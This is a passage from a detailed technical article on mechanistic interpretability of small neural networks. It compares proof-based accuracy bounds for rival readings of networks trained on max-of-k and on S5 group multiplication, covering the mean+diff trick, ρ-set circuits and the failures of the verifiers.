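with an R² of 0.41. This means that differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. The other 59% comes from something else. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 130, so a network one standard deviation above the average would be expected to get a bound only 2.6 percentage points higher. For lists of five the R² was 0.37, and for lists of ten and twenty it was 0.23 and 0.22. In another set of networks, with lists of ten and 128 possible values instead of 64, it was 0.42. These are all figures for the class with the clearest trend.

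Part of this correlation is also built in, because the verifiers in this class calculate their allowance for error from the size of the remainder, which is essentially the second singular value. A network with a larger remainder gets a larger allowance, and so a lower bound. The correlation confirms that the method works as designed, since the bound falls when a reading gets more wrong about the weights, but it doesn't show that bounds track understanding in some broader sense.

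Gross and colleagues applied one explanation to many networks that fitted it more or less well. Settling the dispute over the group networks instead requires comparing several explanations of the same network, and these differ in kind, not just in how closely one number matches. *Evaluating Explanations* nevertheless takes Gross and colleagues to have shown that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs, and recommends the method for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism. The max-of-four experiment makes that plausible, but it didn't compare rival explanations.

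### One reading, very different bounds

The third and fourth rows of the table matter most for ranking readings. The two proofs use the same reading, take about the same compute and leave about the same number of dimensions unexplained, but one gives a bound of 70.2% and the other 34.9%. The whole difference comes from an algebraic device that Gross and colleagues call the *mean+diff trick*.

The verifier must find the smallest lead that the right answer can have over a wrong one. In simplified form, this lead is the sum of the attention head's contribution, which depends on the wrong answer and the largest number in the list, and the direct path's contribution, which depends on the wrong answer and the last number. Trying every combination of wrong answer, largest number and last number would take 64³ = 262,144 sums, which is too many for a sub-cubic proof. Such a proof can only use two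 of the three at a time.

Suppose there are just two wrong answers, P and Q, two possible last numbers, A and B, and two possible largest numbers, M and N, with these contributions to the right answer's lead:

| | Lead over P | Lead over Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct path, last number A** | 5 | −5 |
| **Direct path, last number B** | 6 | −4 |
| **Attention head, largest number M** | −3 | 7 |
| **Attention head, largest number N** | −2 | 8 |

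The right answer's smallest lead is 5 − 3 = 2 over P and −5 + 7 = 2 over Q, so it always wins. But a verifier that adds the lowest direct-path entry, −5, to the lowest attention entry, −3, gets a lower bound of −8, which can't prove that the right answer wins. This bound is too low because the −5 comes from Q and the −3 from P, and no single wrong answer has both.

The direct path depends a lot on the wrong answer and very little on the last number. The verifier therefore averages the direct path over the last numbers, which gives 5.5 for P and −4.5 for Q. It adds each average to the attention head's entries for the same wrong answer, which gives 2.5 and 3.5 for both P and Q. The lowest total is 2.5, and the direct path never falls more than 0.5 below its average, so the lead is at least 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This bound is exact in this example.

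In general, write f(x, y) for the direct path's contribution with last number x and wrong answer y, g(y, z) for the attention head's contribution with largest number z, and m(y) for the average of f(x, y) over all x. Then

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [m(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − m(y)].

This holds for any numbers, because the first term adds m(y) and the second subtracts it. Each minimum on the right involves only two variables, so with 64 values for each variable the calculation takes about 12,000 simple steps instead of 262,144. The bound is good only when f varies little with x. If the direct path depended strongly on the last number, this method could give a worse bound than the crude one.

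The trick also raised the average bound for longer lists, from 40.5% to 70.5% with five numbers, from 53.9% to 67.4% with ten and from 48.6% to 56.1% with twenty. In the first version of the paper the gain for lists of four was much smaller, from 75.8% to 83.2%.

The trick does reflect understanding of the network, since it helps only because the direct path hardly depends on the last number. But the reading already included this fact, and the verifier without the trick did not use it. A bound therefore measures how much of a reading the proof's writer was able to use, which depends on skill with inequalities as well as on the reading. If two rival readings of a network gave bounds of 35% and 70%, the gap could be due entirely to a better proof for one of them.

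The mean+diff trick isn't the only algebraic choice that affects the bound. Apart from brute force and the cubic proof, the 102 strategies combine ten ways to limit the error in the attention scores with five ways to handle the direct path, each with and without the mean+diff trick. These 100 strategies start from the same reading and differ mainly in their algebra. Some replace the direct path's table with a simpler approximation and then have to limit the resulting error. Using singular values alone to do this gave an average bound of about 0.0003%, or 57 of the 16.8 million lists. A second method also takes into account that only differences between logits affect the prediction, so an error shared by all the answers doesn't matter. It raised the bound to about 63% with about the same amount of computation. Someone who tried only the first method would have had to report a vacuous bound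 for a reading that is largely correct.

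## What third reading was found, and how does it relate to the first two?

Neither team had worked out which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and looked for a pattern in those combinations. They found that the weights come from small sets of vectors that the group only rearranges, and they based a third reading on these sets.

### Vectors that a group rearranges

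The triangle irrep of S3 moves almost every point of the plane, but it rearranges the triangle's three corners among themselves. *ρ-set* is Wu and colleagues' term for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ rearranges in this way.

The four-dimensional standard irrep of S5, which shuffles five coordinates that add up to zero, has a similar set of five vectors, v₁ to v₅. The first is v₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and each of the others has its 0.8 in the position given by its subscript. A permutation that sends 1 to 3 turns v₁ into v₃. The five vectors have equal length, and any two form an angle of about 104.5 degrees, so they are evenly spaced in four dimensions, like the corners of the triangle in two. In three dimensions the same arrangement is a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues recovered one from the weights of a network trained on S4, the permutations of four objects.

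Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, since a group with 120 elements can send it to at most 120 places. The sets in trained networks are much smaller. The vector v₁ can be sent to only five places because the 24 permutations that leave 1 in place don't move it.

### One neuron for each pair of vectors

According to the new reading, the neurons form groups, called circuits. Each circuit has one irrep ρ, one ρ-set B and one fixed vector a. Each neuron in it has two vectors v and v′ from B, which may be the same. Apart from scale, its weights are

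l(x) = v · ρ(x)a,

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)v′,

u(z) = −v · ρ(z)v′.

The dot stands for the *dot product*, which multiplies matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results.

When v = v₁, v′ = v₅ and a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the left and right weights are exactly those in Stander and colleagues' example of a neuron that detects whether x ⋆ y sends 5 to 1. The formula also fixes the output weight, which the coset reading barely constrains, at −0.8 for the 24 answers that send 5 to 1 and 0.2 for the other 96.

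A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in B, so the standard irrep needs 5 × 5 = 25. Its contribution to the logit of z is

f(z | x, y) = −Σ [v · ρ(z)v′] · ReLU[v · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)v′],

where the sum runs over all v and v′ in B. In trained networks several neurons often share a pair, but their combined strength is about the same for every pair. A network usually contains several circuits and adds up their scores.

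A complete circuit doesn't need the second, sign-flipped neuron that the coset reading paired with each detector. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 parts cancel across all pairs because the vectors in B add up to zero. The 25 neurons together therefore act as if each responded to the absolute value of its sum.

### Why the score depends on one permutation

The formula contains x, y and z separately, but the score depends only on the combination x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹. To show this, define p = ρ(x⁻¹)v and q = ρ(y)v′. The matrices of ρ only rotate and reflect, so applying the same matrix to both vectors doesn't change their dot product. This gives

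v · ρ(x)a = p · a,

a · ρ(y)v′ = a · q,

v · ρ(z)v′ = p · ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)q.

As v runs through B, so does p, because ρ(x⁻¹) only rearranges B. The same holds for v′ and q. The sum over all v and v′ is therefore also a sum over all p and q:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ [p · ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)q] · ReLU[a · (p − q)].

If g = x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, then z = x ⋆ g ⋆ y, so g is the permutation you would have to insert between x and y to make z the right answer. When z is already right, g is the identity.

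Wu and colleagues call this property *bi-equivariance*. If one multiplies x by a group element on the left, or y by one on the right, each logit keeps its value but moves to the answer multiplied by the same element on the same side. All 14,400 input pairs therefore produce the same 120 logits in different orders, with the same margin, so a verifier can check the idealized model on a single pair.

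The network's design does not enforce bi-equivariance. The derivation holds only if every pair of vectors is present with equal strength and all the neurons in a circuit share the same a. In just under half of the 100 networks, one of these conditions fails. Wu and colleagues suggest that training favors a shared a because sharing it makes the margin uniform. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a network with the largest possible margin for the size of its weights must have the same margin on every input.

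### Why the right answer gets the highest score

For the standard irrep, one can work out the score by hand. The product p · ρ(g)q is 0.8 if g sends q to p, and −0.2 otherwise. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the formula becomes

score = 8 − Σ ReLU[a(g(j)) − a(j)], with j running from 1 to 5,

where a(j) is the j-th coordinate of a. The sum adds up how far g moves numbers to places with a higher value of a, and ignores moves to lower values. I call this total the climb of g in the table below.

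| g | Climb | Score |
|---|---|---|
| identity (z is the right answer) | 0 | 8 |
| swaps 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| swaps 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| swaps 1 and 5 | 8 | 0 |
| swaps 1 and 5, and also 2 and 4 | 12 | −4 |

Any permutation other than the identity moves at least one number to a higher value, so every wrong answer scores less than 8. The closest wrong answers score 6, which gives a margin of 2. In general, the margin of this circuit is the smallest gap between two coordinates of a. Changing the 2 in a to 3.99 shrinks the margin to 0.01. Like the coset reading, the ρ-set reading doesn't exclude such weights, but it shows exactly how much they reduce the margin. It also leaves only the five coordinates of a to check, instead of separate weights for every neuron.

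Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest score for any a, although it can tie with others if two coordinates are equal. Their proof requires that the permutation matrices for the vectors of B, with one coordinate per vector, split into just the irrep itself and the trivial one. The standard irrep of any group of permutations meets this condition, as does one of the five-dimensional irreps of S5, which permutes a set of six vectors.

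For the remaining irreps they give only an informal reason. When z is the right answer, ρ(g) changes nothing, so the product in each term is p · q. This product is largest when p and q are the same vector, but then the ReLU factor is zero, so the terms that would lower the right answer's score the most drop out. The lack of a general proof matters little for a particular network, because anyone can compute the circuit's 120 scores and check them.

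The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. Its ρ-set consists of the numbers 1 and −1, so the general formula would need four neurons, as in the multiplication formula of Chughtai and colleagues. If s(x) is the sign of x, two neurons are enough:

s(z) − s(z) · ReLU[s(x) − s(y)] − s(z) · ReLU[s(y) − s(x)] = s(x)s(y)s(z).

The two ReLUs add up to |s(x) − s(y)|, which equals 1 − s(x)s(y). The right-hand side is 1 for answers with the correct sign and −1 for the others. The first term, s(z), doesn't depend on the inputs, so the network can store it in the bias. Wu and colleagues found that in trained networks the bias, which had no role in the coset reading, is close to a multiple of s(z).

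### How Wu and colleagues found the structure

They started from the earlier finding that each neuron's weights come from one irrep, ρ. For each neuron they fitted three matrices A, B and C, so that the left weight is approximately tr[ρ(x)A], the right weight tr[ρ(y)B] and the output weight tr[ρ(z)C]. For the standard irrep, each matrix has 16 entries, which are fitted to 120 weights.

The first pattern was that C is approximately a positive multiple of the product BA. Wu and colleagues had guessed this from a similar relation in networks trained on modular addition. They then saw that all three matrices have rank one, so two vectors determine each matrix. One of A's two vectors matched one of B's, and this shared vector, which is the a in the formula, was also nearly the same in all neurons with the same irrep.

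That left two vectors per neuron. A standard clustering algorithm sorted them into a few tight clusters, and the vectors from the right weights were the negatives of those from the left weights. The two vectors varied independently, so every combination of clusters occurred. Wu and colleagues then applied the irrep's matrices to the cluster centers and found that each center landed close to another one, which meant the clusters were a ρ-set. In some networks the neurons of one irrep split into several such sets, each with its own complete collection of pairs.

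Matrices of rank one are typical of irreps that can be written with real numbers, as all irreps of S5 can. In groups with other kinds of irreps, Wu and colleagues found matrices of rank two or four. They suspect that the networks use the same method there with complex numbers.

Later theoretical work explains part of this. He and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of training, each neuron's three matrices end up with rank one, and each is proportional to a product of the other two, which includes the relation between C and BA. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that multiply longer sequences of group elements. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues consider their rank-one result essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. But rank one alone doesn't guarantee a small ρ-set, because any vector v, even one that the group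 sends to 120 different places, gives a rank-one matrix.

### What the earlier readings got right

Wu and colleagues compare three properties that a function on the group, such as a neuron's left weights, can have. The function is *irrep-sparse* if it is a weighted sum of the matrix entries of a single irrep, the property Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is *coset-concentrated* if it is constant on the cosets of some subgroup with more than one element, the property Stander and colleagues observed. It is a *projected ρ-set* if it has the form a · ρ(x)v, where some group element other than the identity leaves v unchanged.

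A projected ρ-set has both of the other properties. It is irrep-sparse because a · ρ(x)v is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x). It is coset-concentrated because the elements that leave v in place form a subgroup H, and ρ(x ⋆ h)v equals ρ(x)v for any h in H. For v₁, this subgroup consists of the 24 permutations that leave 1 in place. If g sends v to v′, the elements that leave v′ in place are the products g ⋆ h ⋆ g⁻¹ with h in H. The subgroups for a neuron's two inputs are therefore conjugate, as Stander and colleagues had found.

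Conversely, any function with both properties is a projected ρ-set. Suppose f is constant on the cosets of H. Represent each coset by a vector with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. The group permutes these vectors, and f(x) is the dot product of a fixed list of values with the vector that x sends a chosen starting vector to. The permutation matrices split into irreps, so f splits into one term for each. If f uses only one irrep, a single term remains, and it has the form a · ρ(x)v. Here v is the part of the starting vector that lies in the irrep's space, and the group permutes the corresponding parts of all the coset vectors just as it permutes the cosets.

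Neither property is enough on its own. The trace of the standard irrep, for example, is irrep-sparse but not coset-concentrated. A function can also be coset-concentrated without being irrep-sparse. One such function is 1 for permutations that send the pair {4, 5} to itself, in either order, and 0 for all others. It is constant on the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but even after its average is subtracted, it is a nearly even mixture of the standard irrep and a five-dimensional one.

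Together, the two earlier observations describe each set of input weights as fully as the ρ-set reading does, but they leave out how a neuron's output weights depend on its input weights and how the neurons relate to one another. The proof of bi-equivariance depends on both, because it requires the output weights to match the input weights, every pair of vectors to be present, and all neurons to share the same a.

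Wu and colleagues describe their reading as a step towards unifying the other two. For the standard irrep, though, its mechanism is much closer to the coset reading. The 25 neurons are the 25 coset detectors, with more precise weights, and no part of the network multiplies two matrices. The final score and the trace in the representation reading are both weighted sums of the entries of ρ(g), but they generally give different logits. The trace gives the same score to all ten permutations g that swap two numbers, while the circuit in the example above gives them scores from 0 to 6.

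The coset reading fits less well for the other four-dimensional irrep, which Wu and colleagues call sign-standard. Because of the extra sign, an odd permutation that sends 1 to 3 turns v₁ into −v₃, so the smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their negatives. By the formula, a neuron's output weight is −0.8 for the 12 answers in the coset it detects, but −0.2, 0.2 or 0.8 for the rest. The coset reading's guarantee of perfect accuracy requires, among other conditions, that a neuron give equal output weights to all answers outside its coset, and these weights break that condition.

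Like the coset reading, the ρ-set reading doesn't explain why a neuron uses only one irrep when its cosets would allow several. The best explanation so far is a proof by He and colleagues about idealized training.

### Why networks learn some irreps more often

The ρ-set reading also helps explain why networks learn the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors. The standard irrep's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the sign-standard irrep's has ten, so its circuit needs 100. The table compares these requirements with how often the irreps appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks.

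| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2, with the cheaper circuit | most often |
| Standard | 5 | 25 | most often |
| First five-dimensional | 6 | 36 | less often |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | never |

(Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep in one place, but their own list of the ways S5 can act on cosets contains a set of ten.)

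The complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep wouldn't fit into a network with 128 neurons. The order of the irreps by set size only roughly matches their order by frequency, although Wu and colleagues write that the two are the same. The first five-dimensional irrep needs about a third as many neurons as the second or the sign-standard irrep, yet Chughtai and colleagues report that networks learned all three about equally often. Dimension alone would also predict most of the table. The main evidence that set size is the better predictor is the comparison between the two four-dimensional irreps, and Wu and colleagues already knew that result when they proposed the explanation.

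Set size can't be the only influence, and *Math for AI safety* still lists the choice of irreps as an open problem. For commutative groups, He and colleagues proved that in their idealized training each neuron is equally likely to end up with any irrep except the trivial one, whatever the size of its ρ-sets. The neuron almost always ends up with the irrep that is strongest in it at the start. Marchetti and colleagues show that, in their setting, networks that start from very small weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group elements. Training networks with well over 400 neurons on S5 would test the set-size explanation more directly, since the six-dimensional irrep should then begin to appear.

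## How were the readings turned into proofs, and what did the proofs show?

Wu and colleagues wrote one verifier for the coset reading and one for their own ρ-set reading. Both are built the same way, so they differ mainly in what each uses from its reading. Wu and colleagues report no verifier for the representation reading, although their name for the ρ-set verifier, V_irrep, makes it easy to mistake for one. The representation reading doesn't explain the ReLU step, so a verifier based on it would have no obvious way to avoid running the network on every pair of inputs.

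### Margin against distance

The recipe has four steps:

1. Use the reading to build an idealized model.
2. Find a lower bound on the idealized model's margin.
3. Find an upper bound on the *distance*, the amount by which the real network's margin can fall short of the idealized one.
4. Count the pairs on which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

Write f for the real network's logits and f̃ for the idealized model's. For the right answer c and any wrong answer w,

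f(c) − f(w) = [f̃(c) − f̃(w)] − [f̃(c) − f(c)] − [f(w) − f̃(w)].

The first bracket is at least the idealized margin. The second is the amount by which the real network scores the right answer lower than the idealized model does. The third is at most the largest error in any wrong answer's logit. This gives the distance:

distance = [f̃(c) − f(c)] + max |f(w) − f̃(w)|,

where the maximum runs over all wrong answers. The first term keeps its sign, so the distance shrinks if the real network scores the right answer higher than the idealized model does.

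The table shows a worked example for two pairs, using invented numbers. The idealized logits are those of the 25-neuron circuit for the standard irrep, which gives the right answer a logit of 8 and the closest wrong answers a logit of 6.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized margin | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Real logit of the right answer | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Verifier's limit on the error in a wrong answer's logit | 0.6 | 1.8 |
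| Distance | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 |
| Highest wrong logit the verifier can't rule out | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Actual highest wrong logit | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Result | certified | counted as wrong |

On pair A, the right answer is ahead by at least 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, whatever the wrong answers' exact logits are. The network also gets pair B right, by 7.5 − 6.4 = 1.1, but the verifier can't rule out a wrong answer with a logit of 7.8, so it has to count the pair as wrong.

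### Making the distance cheap to bound

Steps 2 and 3 take as long as brute force if done directly. The two verifiers use their readings to shorten step 2 and an inequality about vector lengths to shorten step 3.

Let hᵢ be the output of neuron i after the ReLU for a given pair (x, y), and mark the idealized model's quantities with a tilde. The error in the logit of z splits into three parts:

f(z) − f̃(z) = Σ [uᵢ(z) − ũᵢ(z)] hᵢ + Σ ũᵢ(z) [hᵢ − h̃ᵢ] + [b(z) − b̃(z)].

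The first sum comes from errors in the output weights, the second from errors in the neurons' outputs, and the last part from the bias. Each sum is a dot product of two lists of 128 numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A case with three neurons shows what this saves and what it costs. Suppose the neurons' outputs are 3, 0 and 4, and the errors in their output weights for some answer are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. The resulting error in the logit is 0.3 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.5. The two lengths are 5 and 0.3, so the inequality puts the error at no more than 1.5. This limit is three times too high, but the 0.3 depends only on the answer and the 5 only on the input pair. The verifier can therefore compute the 120 lengths for the answers once, keep the largest, and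 reuse it for every pair:

error in any logit ≤ D · |h| + E · |h − h̃| + B.

Here D is the greatest length of the output-weight errors for any answer, E is the greatest length of the idealized output weights, and B is the largest error in the bias. For each pair, the verifier then needs only the lengths of h and h − h̃, plus the exact error on the one right answer. This takes about 500 multiplications per pair, or 7 million in total, compared with 221 million for brute force. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube.

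(Wu and colleagues also give a cheaper version. The length of h can't exceed the length of the left weights for x plus the length of the right weights for y, and a similar limit holds for h − h̃. With these limits, the verifier doesn't have to go through the pairs at all. The resulting bound is looser, and neither verifier uses it.)

The inequality bounds the error in the worst case, where all the small errors combine in the most harmful way. If the errors in the output weights were random, the largest error they caused among the 120 answers would typically be about a quarter of that bound. The gap would be wider with more neurons. Gross and colleagues call errors without a pattern "structureless" and name their build-up as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

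Nothing in this calculation depends on groups. In the interview with Filan, Gross says such a proof has to explain both how the idealized model gets the right answer, which takes mathematics specific to the task, and why this particular network behaves approximately like the idealized model. Gross agrees that the second part is "fiddly", but says the tools developed for the network that finds the largest number worked in exactly the same way for the group networks.

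### The coset verifier

The coset verifier receives a list that assigns each neuron a subgroup H and a group element g. Together these determine the conjugate subgroup for the neuron's other input and the set of products that the neuron is supposed to detect. To make the list, Wu and colleagues gave each neuron the largest subgroup for which less than 1% of the variation in its weights remained within cosets.

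The verifier first checks that the listed subsets are subgroups. Then it builds the idealized model. It replaces each neuron's left and right weights with their averages over the relevant cosets, and gives all answers outside the detected set their average output weight. Each answer inside the set keeps its own output weight or gets that average, whichever is lower. The verifier sets the bias to zero because the coset reading doesn't include one.

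The reading doesn't specify how strongly a detector responds when the product is outside its set, so the verifier has to assume the worst case. For each set, it finds the smallest total output that the set's neurons produce for any product outside the set, and uses that minimum for all such products. For example, the detector with left weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and its sign-flipped partner have a combined output that ranges from 2 to 8 and averages 4 across the cases outside the set, but the verifier counts it as 2 in every case.

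If a set has just one neuron, the verifier has to treat that neuron's contribution as zero everywhere, because the neuron outputs zero for some products outside its set. The 25-neuron circuit with the same weights has only one neuron in every set. It always gives the right answer and fits the coset description exactly, but this verifier would find a margin of zero and return a bound of 0%. The reading doesn't cover how the neurons work together, so the verifier can't use the fact that other neurons respond where one outputs zero.

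The verifier calculates a margin for each right answer from these smallest outputs and the output weights. The published formula mistakenly multiplies a set's smallest total output by the sum of its neurons' output-weight differences, which gives too large a result when several neurons share a set. For example, two identical neurons, each with an output of 1 and a difference of 1, contribute 2 to the margin, but the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4. A sound verifier would have to use the smallest difference instead of the sum. The mistake favors the coset reading, so it can't be the reason for that reading's poor result.

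The last step is also strict. Each of the 120 possible products arises from 120 input pairs. The verifier accepts a product only if its margin exceeds the distance for all 120 pairs, so a single failure makes it reject the other 119 as well.

The missing bias caused a further problem, because in an ordinary network the large difference between the highest and lowest bias would add to the distance on every pair. For the coset verifier, Wu and colleagues therefore trained additional networks without a bias. This didn't help much, because the same pattern, which raises even answers and lowers odd ones, turned up in the output weights, spread evenly over the neurons. It makes the output weights outside a set unequal, whereas the idealized model makes them equal.

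### The ρ-set verifier

The ρ-set verifier receives more information about each neuron: its irrep, the ρ-set it belongs to, its two vectors from that set and the vector a. This information comes from an automated version of the analysis in which Wu and colleagues discovered the ρ-sets. The automated analysis assigns a neuron to the irrep that best fits its left weights, if that irrep accounts for at least 95% of their variation.

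Sorting the vectors into clusters is the most fragile part, so Wu and colleagues ran the process several times on each network and kept the list that gave the highest bound. This selection is harmless because every attempt gives a true lower bound, whereas picking the best of several attempts in an ordinary statistical test would bias the result.

Before using the list, the verifier checks the conditions for bi-equivariance. It applies the irrep's matrices to each supposed ρ-set to confirm that they only rearrange its vectors. It also checks that all neurons in a circuit share the same a, and that every pair of vectors has the same total strength. This last condition is different for the sign circuit, because that circuit can work with fewer neurons.

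If the checks succeed, the verifier computes the idealized weights from the vectors. Because all input pairs then have the same margin, it runs the idealized model on only one of them, which takes 120 × 128 = 15,360 multiplications. It then uses the inequality above to bound the distance for each pair and counts the pairs whose distance is below the common margin. Unlike the coset verifier, it tests each pair separately.

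A false list fails the checks if its vectors don't form a ρ-set. A list that describes a flawless circuit unrelated to the network's weights passes the checks and may have a large margin, but its idealized weights are far from the real ones, and this distance makes the bound very weak.

### The results for S5

Wu and colleagues trained their 100 S5 networks on the same sample of input pairs but from different random starting points. The table gives the average results.

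| Verifier | Networks | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | all 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset | every network tried | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set | all 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set | the 55 that fit the ρ-set reading | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The coset verifier never gave a bound above 0%, even for the networks without a bias. It found positive margins for its idealized models, but the distances were larger than those margins. In one network that Wu and colleagues use as an example, the ρ-set verifier certifies all 14,400 pairs, while the coset verifier certifies none. How much the 0% counts against the coset reading depends on how much of it comes from the verifier's pessimistic assumptions.

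The bound for the ρ-set reading averaged 50.4%, but hardly any individual network had a bound near that average. About half of the networks got a bound near 100%, and most of the others got 0%. Such all-or-nothing results are expected from the method because the idealized margin is the same for every pair, which makes the pairs tend to pass or fail together.

The 55 networks that fit the reading had an average bound of 91.7%. That accounts for the whole of the 50.4% average across all 100 networks, so the 45 that don't fit contributed practically nothing. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 55 (the repeated 45 is a coincidence). The remaining ten must therefore have averaged between 54% and 77%, so a few networks got a mediocre or poor bound even though they fit the reading.

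Brute force, which uses no reading of the network, could check about 34% of the input pairs in 0.75 seconds and certify that share. The ρ-set verifier certifies more than this on average, and much more on the 55 networks that fit, but it returns 0% on some networks. Its advantage is much larger when computation is measured in multiplications, because the 7 million it uses would complete only about 3% of the brute-force calculation. Wu and colleagues use running time as a stand-in for the amount of computation, but the two evidently don't match closely here.

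Topos Institute's slide deck *Compact Proofs* (2024) lists the group networks as an application that provides "ground truth" for comparing approaches to interpretability. That is reasonable for the successful proofs, because a proved accuracy bound of 95% holds regardless of disagreements about methods. It doesn't fit the failures, since a bound of 0% is true even of a network that is always right.

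### What the failed proofs exposed

Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which the ρ-set verifier had failed and found that many departed from the reading in one of two ways, which they call "a-bad" and "ρ-bad".

In an a-bad network, the neurons of a circuit don't all share the same vector a. In a ρ-bad network, some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set have no neuron. Both problems break bi-equivariance. Suppose we multiply x on the left by the permutation that swaps 1 and 2. In a complete circuit, the neurons for v₁ now produce the outputs that the neurons for v₂ produced before, and vice versa, so the logits move to different answers but keep their values. If the neurons for v₁ use a different a, however, their outputs don't match the earlier ones. If there is no neuron for v₁ and v₅, nothing reproduces the output that the neuron for v₂ and v₅ gave before. In either case the logits'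 values change, so the margin may differ between input pairs.

Running the idealized model once is then no longer enough. A verifier could run it on every pair, but that would take as long as checking the real network by brute force.

The a-bad networks also have a higher loss and larger weights than networks with a constant a. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that training left them in a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights is an improvement. The vectors a for the standard irrep vary within these networks, but they all lie in a single plane of the four-dimensional space. For the ρ-bad networks, Wu and colleagues speculate that the neurons approximate the complete sum over pairs by numerical integration, as others have described for networks trained on modular addition. They don't claim to understand either kind of network fully.

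Checks on single neurons would not have revealed these differences, because the observations behind both earlier readings hold in all 100 networks. The networks differ in how their neurons combine. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying to prove bounds and failing. Without the proofs, they could easily have found the complete circuit in a few networks and assumed that the rest worked the same way.

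The bound of 0% didn't identify the cause, though. Wu and colleagues had to find it by inspecting the weights, since a weak inequality could have produced the same bound. They started their search for departures from networks on which the proof had failed, so a network that happened to get a good bound may have faced less scrutiny, which also affects the figure of 91.7%. The division into 55 and 45 isn't arbitrary, because anyone can check from the weights, without a proof, whether a circuit is complete and has a constant a. But 50.4% is the better measure of how far the reading and its verifier cover the networks that training produces.

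### Two smaller groups

The reading covers other groups less well. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S4 and 100 on *A5*, the 60 even permutations of five objects. They got useful bounds for some of the networks for each group. Every run, including brute force, took less than a second.

| Group | Elements | Neurons | Networks that don't fit the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 120 | 128 | 45% |
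| S4 | 24 | 64 | 48% |
| A5 | 60 | 256 | 78% |

Wu and colleagues also trained the S4 networks on a sample 80% as large as the multiplication table, instead of 40%, because the table has only 576 entries. They left out the bias for A5 because in S5 networks it mainly supports the sign circuit, and every element of A5 is even.

The totals for S4 and S5 are close, but missing pairs were a much more common cause for S4. Wu and colleagues observe that networks tend to miss pairs when a group's ρ-sets are large relative to the group. Symmetric groups have unusually small ρ-sets. S5, for example, has 120 elements but a ρ-set of only five vectors. In a network trained on A5, Wu and colleagues found a ρ-set of 12 vectors, arranged like the corners of an icosahedron. A complete circuit for it needs 144 neurons, more than the S5 networks had in total.

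Wu and colleagues tried to keep the A5 networks from missing pairs by giving them 256 neurons and by weakening weight decay, the part of training that pushes weights towards zero. Neither change had a noticeable effect, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although 256 neurons are still too few for two complete icosahedron circuits. S5 is among the most favorable groups for the ρ-set reading, so the reading's results on S5 are a poor guide to how well it would do on groups in general.

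### The attempt to bound the loss

Wu and colleagues also tried to prove upper bounds on the loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on how confident the network is. An answer that wins by 0.01 counts the same toward accuracy as one that wins by 10. They reused their work on accuracy in two ways.

The first starts from the margin that the verifier can guarantee for the real network on a given pair, which is the idealized margin minus the distance. Call it M. In the worst case, all 119 wrong answers are exactly M below the right one, and so

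loss ≤ log(1 + 119 · e^(−M)).

For pair A in the invented example, M is 1.3 and the limit on the loss is about 3.5. A network that scored all answers equally would have a loss of 4.8, while the real networks that fit the reading have losses of about 0.03. To prove a loss that low, the verifier would need to guarantee a margin of about 8.3 on a typical pair. A margin barely above zero proves that an answer is right but gives only a very weak limit on the loss.

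The second way is to compute the idealized model's loss exactly, which bi-equivariance makes possible with one input pair, and then bound how much the real network's loss can differ from it. If d is the Euclidean length of the vector of errors in the 120 logits, the losses can differ by at most √2 · d. Because d combines the errors in all the logits, it can be large even when each error is small. An error of 0.5 in each logit gives d ≈ 5.5, which allows the loss to rise by up to 7.7. Wu and colleagues also tried a finer inequality that uses the slope of the loss, but its d²/4 term alone would be 7.5 in this example.

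Neither approach gave a meaningful bound, although any finite limit on loss excludes something, because a network that is confidently wrong can have a loss far above 4.8. Wu and colleagues weren't surprised, since they had only crudely adapted a method designed for accuracy, and they expect that better bounds would require new techniques. For the 45 networks with an accuracy bound of at least 95%, the same reading and nearly the same calculation therefore gave an excellent bound on accuracy and a useless one on loss. Anyone who ranks readings by their bounds has to choose which quantity to bound, and Wu and colleagues warn that it must be one that matters for the task.

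## Was the comparison fair to the losing readings?

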